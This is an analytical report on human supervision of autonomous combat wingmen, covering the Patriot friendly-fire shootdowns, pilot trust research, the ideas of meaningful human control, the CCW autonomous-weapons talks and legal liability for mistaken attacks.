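The second shootdown followed an attempt to prevent a repeat of the first. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains that after the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch. So crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, which meant it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

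On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer overseeing the engagement at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the crews should prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

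Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Either would be mode confusion. The standby setting had given the crews a simple way to hold fire, but it also meant that an order to prepare would cause batteries in automatic mode to attack.

The official summary differs from Hawley's account mainly on whether anyone meant to fire. A press report reposted by the AI Incident Database quotes the summary as finding that operators believed they had accurately detected a hostile missile and that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries misidentified the aircraft and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, which the summary did not specify. Hawley explains the mechanism better, but he wrote more than a decade later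 and had long opposed the Army's use of automatic mode.

An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop the attack after launch. Hawley thought this was unjustified because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. When Central Command released its summary, its spokeswoman said that "no disciplinary action was warranted", which suggests that commanders did not follow the recommendation.

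The Patriot's error rate depends on which incidents are counted. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, shot down the two aircraft and targeted a third coalition aircraft. Hawley counts the two shootdowns among 11 engagements, so 18 per cent hit a friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to predict a future error rate, but they show how crews could shoot down two friendly aircraft in a fortnight with a system that destroyed every Iraqi missile it fired at.

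### Why the crews trusted the system

An engineer told Hawley that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft were also flying. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not control those engagements quickly enough. Hawley writes that the Army's satisfaction with the results led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust. He warned colleagues about this in 1992 but did not persuade them. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, the head of Army air defence, asked how a crew could be alert at the right moment when its work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom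 followed by one minute of panic."

A supervising pilot is unlikely to be bored for so long during a sortie, but may approve dozens of correct requests before receiving a false one. The Patriot crews also had an institutional reason to trust their system. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of its Aegis air defence system and concludes that organisations can use similar technology very differently. It traces the bias to training, processes and policies, which one alert operator can do little to change.

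*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. It argues that accidents are more likely when developers hear from operators only during final testing, because by then it is too late to change the basic design. This helps explain how a confusing interface reaches a crew, though it does not excuse commanders who tell that crew to trust it. The argument favours letting fighter pilots try the wingmen's attack controls while engineers can still redesign them.

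The Army then lost trust in Patriot. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, humans were "in the loop" in both shootdowns but did not understand what the system was doing, and the US military effectively took Patriot offline after the second. Commanders had reason to do this, but a battery that cannot fire gives no protection against a real missile. An air force that overstates what its wingmen can do could face the same choice after one mistaken attack, between risking another and doing without them.

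### Measuring trust in the air

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme tried to measure trust while AI flew dogfights. The programme drew attention in August 2020, when an AI agent beat a human operator 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Colonel Dan Javorsek, a DARPA programme manager, told Nextgov's *Critical Update* (2021) that the real goal was to create human-machine teams, in which the AI would manoeuvre the pilot's own aircraft while the pilot managed the wider battle.

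The University of Iowa studied this arrangement in an L-29, a two-seat training jet. According to the trade report *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated the control inputs and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out. Sensors recorded the test pilots' physical responses, and DARPA looked at where their heads pointed. It also considered miles per disengagement, a self-driving car measure of how far a vehicle travels before a person takes over. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that another part of the programme tested a display of the AI's trustworthiness.

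These measurements can indicate how much a pilot relies on the AI, but not whether that reliance is justified. A pilot who seldom looks at the AI's flying may trust it or may be too busy to look. A long flight without a disengagement may mean the software worked well or the pilot missed its mistakes. To judge whether a pilot trusts the AI too much or too little, researchers also need a record of when the software was right.

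*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports encouraging results for a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Participants flew through real combat manoeuvres with a simulated AI apparently in control, while also doing other combat tasks. With the attention system on, they did those tasks better, trusted the AI more and had a lower mental workload. The better performance is the strongest of these results, because more trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it.

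ACE later let AI directly fly a fighter, a modified two-seat F-16 called the X-62A. In September 2023, it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 near Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA announced the following April that the safety pilots aboard had never needed to switch off the AI during those dogfights. This is good evidence that the software could fly safely under the test rules, but little evidence of whether the pilots trusted it, because even nervous pilots ready to switch it off would have left it on if nothing went wrong.

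An aircraft with a safety pilot is also easier to supervise than a wingman forty miles ahead, because the pilot feels every turn and can take over at once. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found signs that such physical cues affect trust. The study drew on about 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 in a light aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot aboard. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed recordings of their own flights and rated how much they had trusted the software and how much trust they had needed to let it continue.

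The pilots needed more trust in the software during take-off and the most at landing, when mistakes are dangerous and hard to correct. The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch in these phases but not in cruise. During cruise the software consistently flew more precisely than the pilot, and trust slowly grew. But in tests that required violent control movements, the pilots preferred to fly themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control. While taxiing, one pilot sometimes took over only because the software drove too gently.

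The last example shows a weakness in miles per disengagement as a measure, since a pilot can take over out of impatience. The case study is limited because it had only five participants, they gave their ratings afterwards, and the company that developed the software did much of the research. Still, it suggests that a pilot's trust can change within a flight as the risk rises. A supervising pilot who cannot feel a wingman's movements may need an explicit signal when it switches from patrolling to preparing an attack.

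### Do the proposed remedies work?

If the wingman gave reasons when it asked to attack, the pilot might still rely on it too much. In an experiment published by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The participants judged the tone of written reviews and answered logic questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

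The participants were not pilots and their decisions put nobody in danger, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a cockpit, though the reason for it probably does. A wingman's explanation might be that a track is coming directly at the pilot, matches the profile of a missile and has not answered an identification query. The Patriot crew saw the same three signs before they shot down the Tornado. An explanation is more useful if it includes evidence against the attack, such as a nearby airline route or a history of transponder failures.

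**Displayed confidence** has better support. The NDIA briefing cites work by McGuirl and Sarter, who in 2006 reported a simulator experiment with 30 instructor pilots. The pilots flew in icing conditions with an aid that advised them how to respond. Those who saw how the aid's confidence was changing had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

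A confidence score helps only if it is reliable. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested misleading scores in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions with four simulated wingmen. In each mission, they had to distinguish enemy radars from decoys among five tracks. Under the rules, a confidence score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack, but participants could also inspect each wingman's sensor data.

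In the missions where the scores were wrong throughout or wrong at the start, participants followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer tracks correctly. Their trust averaged 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8 in the other missions. It is partly reassuring that they noticed bad advice and relied on it less, but early scores had a lasting effect. When the first three scores in a mission were right and the last two wrong, trust did not differ significantly from trust in a mission where all five were right.

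The study had 28 participants, so it could have missed a modest change in trust. Participants also had an advantage over real pilots because they learned the truth after each decision. A pilot without that feedback would probably be slower to notice that a wingman had become unreliable. The two authors work for CAE, which makes simulators, and they recommend their own trust measure, but neither fact gives them an obvious reason to exaggerate how long early impressions last.

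**Training** can make pilots better at judging drones' requests. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 military aircrew in a simulated low-level flight during which drones proposed targets. For each proposal, they had up to ten seconds to decide whether a statement about the target's position matched an image. Eighteen then practised the same judgement at a computer for about 45 minutes, and everyone flew again the next day.

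Training helped a great deal, but the trained aircrew were still wrong 25 per cent of the time, down from 48 per cent. Their average response time fell from 7.5 to 6 seconds. The untrained group's error rate fell from 51 to 43 per cent, a change that could have been due to chance. Half of the statements were false, so at first both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing. That is a strong reason for caution about asking someone to check targets while flying low.

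The training covered a single visual judgement and did not teach the aircrew when the drones were unreliable. Joint training with a wingman's real software could teach this if it included false requests and feedback on pilots' mistakes. It should also use a realistic mix of traffic, because a pilot who has practised only where half of the tracks are hostile will trust the wingman too much near an airline route.

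**Forced checks** make a person do something before accepting the machine's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose ways to make meals healthier with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Before seeing its advice, some had to make their own choice, others had to wait, and others had to ask for it. These checks reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An air force that chose controls by pilots' preferences might therefore reject the safest ones.

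Checks also take time, as Dudek found in the simulator. If a full check takes 20 seconds, checking all 68 requests in the illustrative example would take nearly 23 minutes. The pilot could save time by doing full checks only where false requests are most likely, such as near airline routes, but planners would have to mark those areas before take-off.

The design of the check also matters. The launcher standby before the F/A-18 shootdown was meant to force a second look, but it failed because a single command both ended the standby and allowed the missile to launch. On a wingman, readying a weapon and approving an attack should be separate actions. The approval control could also stay locked until the pilot confirms the target using a source other than the wingman.

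## When supervision counts as control over an attack

A pilot who approves a wingman's attack helps to cause it but may not control it, because people can press a button without knowing what it will do. Many campaigners and diplomats want "meaningful human control" over weapons, a stricter standard than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09. For an attack to count as a person's decision, that person must have enough knowledge of it, time to consider it and power over it.

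### What an approval has to include

"A pilot who approves a wingman's attack controls it" sounds obvious, but it depends on four other statements:

1. The pilot knew what the wingman was about to attack, and on what evidence.
2. The pilot had time to judge that evidence.
3. The pilot could have refused, and a refusal would have stopped the attack.
4. The pilot understood what the wingman would do next.

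A person can approve an attack even when one of these conditions is not met. In 2003 the Patriot tactical director gave an order to ready the launchers, apparently without realising that a battery would fire.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. It uses an example from the defence analysts Horowitz and Scharre, in which an operator pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. A pilot who approves a request in two seconds may still have judged it properly, if the pilot has followed the track for ten minutes, has heard an E-7 crew confirm where the aircraft took off, and has already decided to attack. But two seconds is too short for a pilot who has just looked up from dodging a missile. Even the trained aircrew in the low-level flight simulator needed about six seconds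 to check one image. A log of response times would not distinguish the two pilots, so investigators would also need to know how long the evidence was on the display and whether the pilot had looked at it.

A refusal can also come too late. If the wingman announces an attack and fires after five seconds unless the pilot objects, a refusal at six seconds comes after launch. Engineers might let the wingman steer a missile away in flight, but only until the missile begins homing by itself. After that, the "refuse" button has no effect, and a display that still offers it misleads the pilot.

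The power to refuse matters less for blame than for prevention. Suppose a pilot studies good evidence for a minute and approves an attack, and engineers later find that the "refuse" button was disconnected. The pilot could not have stopped the attack but still seems responsible for approving it. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza reach a similar view, because their theory bases responsibility on how a person actually came to act, even if no alternative was open. Their view is persuasive about blame, but an air force also wants supervision to prevent mistakes, and it can't do that if the pilot's refusal has no effect.

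In the third hard case, the pilot approves the right attack because of a false display. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a television viewer who sees Federer about to win the Wimbledon final and switches off, believing he will win. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same players. Federer then wins this year's match too. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

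A cockpit display could fail in the same way. Suppose it freezes while showing an enemy bomber, and the wingman then requests approval to attack a different aircraft. The pilot sees the old picture and approves. The second aircraft is also an enemy, but the pilot would have approved the attack even if it had been an airliner. An air force would probably record this as a success, so to find out whether pilots control attacks, it would have to examine some of the successful ones as well as the mistakes.

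### Control by limits set beforehand

A pilot might permit the wingman to attack hostile bombers in one block of sky for ten minutes, without approving any individual attack. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit, or when and where. The pilot therefore lacks the knowledge needed to approve an individual attack.

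Writers disagree about whether limits can make up for this. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Peter Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by following a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. If they use it where it cannot behave as they intend, they are clearly at fault.

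Roorda's view is plausible when the limits keep out aircraft that the software might mistake for enemies. The software in the earlier example wrongly flags 2 per cent of aircraft that are not hostile. If 50 such aircraft cross the block every hour, a ten-minute permission exposes about eight of them, and roughly one in six permissions leads to a mistaken attack. An hour-long permission leads to one mistaken attack on average. If the authorities close the airspace and only one stray aircraft gets in during each permission, the rate falls to one mistaken attack for every 50 permissions.

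Limits on area and time are also more dependable than limits on target type. A wingman can obey area and time limits with an accurate position and a clock, but to obey an order to attack only bombers, it has to recognise a bomber. Its software may mistake an airliner for a bomber, so the pilot cannot rely on the type limit to prevent that attack.

Every limit also depends on a prediction about what will be inside it. A permission that was sensible when the pilot gave it becomes dangerous when the damaged friendly fighter flies home through the block. Prior limits therefore give the pilot real control if the pilot has good reason to expect that, until the permission ends, anything the software attacks within them will be a lawful target.

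### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, wanted a definition of meaningful human control that engineers could use. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Their account treats the person and the machine together as that process, and sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

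**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One way to test this is to change one of those facts and see whether the system's behaviour changes with it. The paper gives the example of image software that distinguished wolves from huskies very well. Researchers found that it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A wingman might similarly learn to recognise bombers by their height and speed because no airliner in its training data flew that way. It could then have an excellent record and still mistake an airliner making an emergency descent for a bomber.

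Testers of a supervised wingman would need to change the facts and the pilot's reasons separately. One test would check whether the wingman holds fire if the target is an airliner on the same path. The other would check whether it stops if the pilot learns that the target is friendly. A wingman with a perfect radar but no working link to the pilot would pass the first test and fail the second. The paper also requires evidence that the system responds properly, so a manufacturer's assurance is not enough.

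Under the tracking condition, the reasons that count may be those of the pilot, a commander, a designer or a legislator. If a wingman does not fire because the rules of engagement forbid an attack the pilot approved, it is tracking the commander's reasons instead of the pilot's. An attack can therefore be under meaningful human control without being under the control of the pilot who approved it.

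**Tracing** requires that the system's action lead back to at least one person who understood it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly during a crash, but is still responsible because they chose earlier to drink and drive. Similarly, a pilot who is too busy to judge a request may be responsible for having chosen, before the fight, a mode that fires unless someone objects.

The person must meet two requirements at once. They must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be able to see that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Suppose a programmer knows that the wingman's radar confuses aircraft near a coast but assumes the pilot will catch any errors. The pilot accepts responsibility for the attack but believes the radar works well everywhere. Each meets one requirement, but the condition fails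 because neither meets both.

Applied to the hard cases, the two conditions give these results:

| Case | Does the attack track the pilot's reasons? | Does it trace back to the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in two seconds after ten minutes of watching | Yes, if the display is accurate | Yes, if the pilot understands the wingman |
| Approval in two seconds by reflex | No, the pilot has not weighed any | Only through an earlier choice, such as accepting a mode that allows no time |
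| Refusal after launch | No | Only if the pilot knowingly chose a mode that fires without consent |
| Correct approval on a frozen display | No, the pilot would have approved an airliner too | Not if the pilot had no way to discover the fault |
| Tight limits and no approval | Yes, if the limits and software exclude other aircraft | Yes, if the pilot understood both |

A pilot also has a duty to check beforehand whether the system will allow proper decisions later. Pilots cannot inspect everything themselves, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and responsibility may trace back to one of them instead. Designers have to make the pilot's checks possible. If an air force changed a wingman's software overnight without explaining the change, the pilot would find it hard to meet the tracing condition the next morning.

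Commanders may also struggle to judge whether to use an autonomous weapon. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general should consider first, including whether civilians are present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff can switch it off at once, how well the software resists tampering and how well the operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that a procedure can guarantee sound answers to all of these questions, and this is their main disagreement with Roorda.

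An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong or unlawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon against a town meets them, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. Meaningful human control does not protect the town in this case, though it does make the commander easier to hold responsible.

### Is the standard too vague, or too slow?

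Critics say "meaningful" is too vague a standard for designing or regulating a weapon. Tracking and tracing only partly solve this problem, because someone must still decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found an ambiguity in the tracking and tracing account and tried to resolve it to make the account easier for designers to apply.

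Defenders can reply that law often uses such standards. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and courts have worked out what that means in fog or near a school. The Delft account also makes the standard depend on context deliberately, since a care robot should respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot should. This is a good defence of the standard as a rule for courts, which can take months over one case, but it does not help an engineer who must decide this year whether a pilot gets five seconds or fifteen. An air force would have to turn the standard into numbers for each kind of mission, and publish at least some of them if it wanted outsiders to believe the control was meaningful.

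Another objection is that approving each shot may be slower and less accurate than setting good limits. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, automated identification, selection and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. An invented example shows how limits could do better than approvals. Suppose the software makes the same 68 requests as before, 19 of them against aircraft that are not hostile. A pilot who checks each request and is wrong about a quarter of each kind would reject about 14 of the false requests and 12 of the correct ones. If planners instead excluded an airline route, they could block 15 of the false requests and only four of the correct ones.

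| Safeguard | Hostile aircraft attacked | Other aircraft attacked | Mistaken share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| Pilot checks every request | about 37 | about 5 | 11% |
| Limits exclude the airline route | 45 | 4 | 8% |
| Both | about 34 | about 1 | 3% |

The limits produce a smaller share of mistakes than the pilot's checks, allow more correct attacks and take none of the pilot's time during the fight. But the example assumes planners know where the false requests will occur. Limits cannot prevent a mistake caused by something unexpected inside the permitted area, whereas a pilot with a working link and a few seconds may recognise the damaged friendly fighter. Using both produces the lowest share of mistakes but misses about 15 hostile aircraft, which may go on to kill people.

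The Holy See and some other opponents of autonomous weapons would reject this comparison because they hold that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however accurate the machine is. Better accuracy counts in favour of limits only for those who think that a person who sets the limits well has made that decision.

### Human control in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on elements of a possible new instrument.

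The experts' drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Article 36 (2025), the disarmament group often credited with the term "meaningful human control", welcomed the text for linking such control to compliance with the law. It also warned against a definition that might require every function to be in one physical unit. This matters for wingmen because one aircraft may find the target and another fire the missile. The experts' *Rolling text* (2025) from December of that year refers to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, which fits such a pair better.

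This draft asked states to control systems through limits set in advance and did not require a person to approve each attack. States were to restrict target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a system could make by itself. They were also to ensure that the system could not significantly change its own mission parameters, and that either people could deactivate it in time or it would deactivate itself. A wingman whose permission expired when its link failed might have met this last requirement.

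The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states for stricter rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wanted them to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles. That would exclude a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day, which may become a lawful target and then stop being one before the weapon strikes. Under such a rule, a wingman with an area permission could presumably attack enemy fighters, but not an airliner that an army had chartered to move troops.

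The experts adopted a final, non-binding text by consensus in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These removals directly affect tracing, because a pilot can hardly understand a wingman that is neither predictable nor explainable. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

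Before the adoption, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the group understood its definition of these weapons to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The group also understood a "specific group of targets" to mean one that people have picked themselves, as in the American directive. Because it is based on capability, the group's definition is probably broader than the directive's, and might cover a wingman that can choose its own targets even if its settings forbid it.

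States also had different ideas of what they had accepted. Human Rights Watch had wanted assurances that only a human could change a system's target and mission parameters. Turkey, which makes the Kızılelma, stated for the record that the text allows autonomous functions within parameters that a person has authorised, including for self-protection, and does not require constant direct control. Turkey might therefore accept a wingman that switched targets to defend itself, but Human Rights Watch might not.

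### The November 2026 review conference

The experts' text went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries favour such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The UN secretary-general, the Pope and the Red Cross also wanted a binding instrument. Ukraine, where both sides in the war use large numbers of drones, supported a protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Turkey had said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for a treaty.

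Published counts of support differ because they measure different things. By September, 76 states had backed moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) notes that 42 countries had joined a statement to that effect a year earlier. The largest figure, 163, counts the states that backed a UN General Assembly committee's October resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

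News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the extension a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that advocacy groups blamed obstruction largely on Russia. According to InfoCom, Russia's procedural objections had led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.

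The mandate goes beyond discussion, because the experts now have to develop an instrument rather than elements of one. But decisions still require consensus, and the states that blocked a treaty still object. The existing laws of war continue to apply to wingmen, and a new binding rule under the convention is unlikely before 2028.

Some observers and former military officials think that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did this and concluded their own treaty in 1997, which the United States and Russia never joined. A treaty made this way could set a standard for the states that accepted it, but it would not bind the US Air Force unless the United States joined.

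## Who is legally responsible for a wingman's mistaken attack

Until states agree on new rules, existing law determines who is responsible for a wingman's mistaken attack. Criminal prosecutions, claims between governments and lawsuits against manufacturers each apply different tests, so a state can owe compensation for an attack that was not a crime. Courts have had little chance to apply any of these tests to autonomous weapons. Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with such a weapon or with other AI-enabled targeting.

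### One airliner, five versions

Suppose the United States is at war and an F-22 pilot is directing four wingmen near the enemy's coast. One wingman detects an aircraft 50 miles away, classifies it as an enemy bomber and shoots it down. The aircraft was a neutral country's airliner carrying 160 people, and it had left its usual route to avoid a storm. A mission commander in a command centre had given the pilot orders. Senior officials had approved the wingman under Directive 3000.09, and a private company had written its software.

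The case has five versions. In none of them did anyone on the American side want to shoot down an airliner.

- **Approved track:** The wingman asked to attack this aircraft, and the pilot agreed.
- **Approved area:** On the commander's orders, the pilot permitted attacks on any hostile aircraft in a block of sky for ten minutes, which made the wingman an autonomous weapon under the directive.
- **Failed link:** The pilot gave the same permission. An E-7 crew then identified the airliner and warned the pilot, who could not reach the wingman because the enemy was jamming the link.
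- **Faulty update:** Engineers had loaded new software overnight, and a fault in it made some airliners look like bombers. The pilot approved the attack without knowing this.
- **False signals:** An enemy decoy flew beside the airliner and broadcast a bomber's radar signals, and the pilot approved the attack.

### Which treaties bind the United States

The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind the United States. It signed Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), but it ratified neither. Customary international law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, also binds the United States and includes many of the protocol's rules.

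The International Criminal Court (ICC) can claim jurisdiction over an American if the crime took place on the territory of a member state, even though the United States is not a member. The United States rejects that claim, so an American pilot is much more likely to face an American court-martial than an ICC trial.

### The duty to check before attacking

The laws of war forbid attacks directed at civilians and require attackers to take precautions, but they do not forbid every mistake. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. For operations in the air, the same article requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths, a standard that may be slightly less demanding. The US military's manual also requires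 feasible precautions, and since 2023 it has required commanders to presume that a person or object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Which precautions are feasible depends on time, equipment and danger. A pilot who is 50 miles from the target and under no immediate threat can ask an E-7 crew where the target took off, but a pilot with a missile ten seconds behind cannot. The mission commander had hours or days to look up airline routes, close off part of the block or shorten the permission. In the approved-area version, it was therefore up to the commander to take the most useful precautions.

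Courts judge an attacker by what they knew, or should have found out, at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They never did, but the judges acquitted him of that charge because the danger had looked real to him at the time.

A mistake is honest if the pilot truly believed the target was a bomber, and reasonable if a careful pilot in the same position would have believed it too. An honest and reasonable mistake is normally not a crime. If everyone else involved with the wingman took proper care, the law is working as intended when no one is convicted. It has failed only if someone was careless with 160 lives and cannot be held legally responsible.

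Investigators would need more than an interview with the pilot to tell the two apart. Bo quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe strikes after which everyone involved can feel blameless. The analyst thinks the commander demanded an unrealistic estimate, and the commander thinks the analyst's information was good. With a wingman, the pilot can also blame the software, and its programmers can blame the pilot who was supposed to check it. Investigators would have to test each claim separately, because even sincere claims could be wrong.

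### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Failing to take precautions can break the laws of war without being a war crime. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The F-22 pilot meant to destroy the aircraft and kill whoever was aboard, but did not mean to attack civilians.

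Under the statute, a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, is also a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A very careless pilot who honestly believed there was a bomber could therefore have a complete defence at the ICC.

Lawyers dispute whether recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, should be enough to convict. A pilot might know that 28 per cent of the software's requests are false, as in the earlier example, and approve one without looking at the evidence. The pilot does not know that the target is civilian, but has knowingly accepted a serious chance that it is. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia might have convicted such a pilot. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, it held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly, but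 not negligently. The ICC has been stricter, and Bo cites a 2008 decision in which its judges required direct intent.

Bo expects the law to move towards tests based on knowledge and risk, because people who work with autonomous systems will mostly supervise them and their typical fault will be failing to stop an attack. Courts would then have to ask whether the person could foresee and understand the risk. Such tests fit a supervising pilot well, who rarely intends a wingman's mistake but may have good reason to expect it.

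The argument against punishing recklessness is that every attack carries some risk, and a pilot who fears prison over each doubtful approval may let a real bomber through. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. This requirement is a strong objection to judges lowering the standard by themselves, but states can still amend the statute or punish recklessness under their own laws.

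Repeated use makes it harder to distinguish risking a mistaken attack from knowing that one will happen. In the earlier example, about one in six ten-minute permissions led to an attack on an aircraft that was not hostile. A commander who issues one such permission can expect no mistaken attack, but one who issues twenty can be about 97 per cent sure of at least one. A defence lawyer would reply that the commander did not know which attack would be mistaken, and that any long air campaign makes some mistakes nearly certain. That reply is much weaker if the commander could have removed most of the risk by excluding an airline route.

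In the approved-area version, a prosecutor must also show that a person carried out the attack. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories under which the strike might be the weapon's own act. Bo reports Gaeta's view that it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the act of the user or commander. The doubt seems small when the wingman did what its permission allowed, since someone who lays a mine has acted even though the victim arrives later. It is much less obvious that the pilot launched the attack if a fault sent the wingman outside the approved area to find a target.

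### What a court martial could charge

American military law also punishes ordinary carelessness, so a court martial could convict a pilot whom the ICC would acquit. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member is guilty of dereliction if they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. If squadron orders required a second source before any attack beyond visual range and the pilot skipped that step, the charge would be fairly easy to prove. Dereliction does not require a death, although a death raises the maximum sentence.

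Negligent homicide requires an unlawful killing through simple negligence, which means taking less care for other people's safety than a reasonably careful person would have in the same circumstances. Involuntary manslaughter is more serious and requires culpable negligence, which means disregarding consequences that the accused could foresee. An honest mistake is a defence to either charge only if it was also reasonable, and this is the main difference from the Rome Statute.

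The phrase "the same circumstances" matters a great deal in a cockpit, because the accused is compared with a careful pilot who is also flying a fighter, watching three other wingmen and perhaps evading a missile. An accused pilot could also argue that earlier failures had made the error all but inevitable. Bo cites the lawyer Jonathan Kwik's term for such mistakes, "forced errors". A pilot who approved an attack while relying on a display that had frozen without warning would have a good defence of this kind.

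Dereliction is the charge that best fits a careless approval, but it also makes it easy to blame the wrong person. According to research on aviation accidents that Bo quotes, responsibility stayed focused on pilots even as automated systems took over more control of the flight. It is simple to prove that a pilot missed a check, but proving that nobody could have completed it in the time the software allowed takes engineers, simulator tests and a willing investigator.

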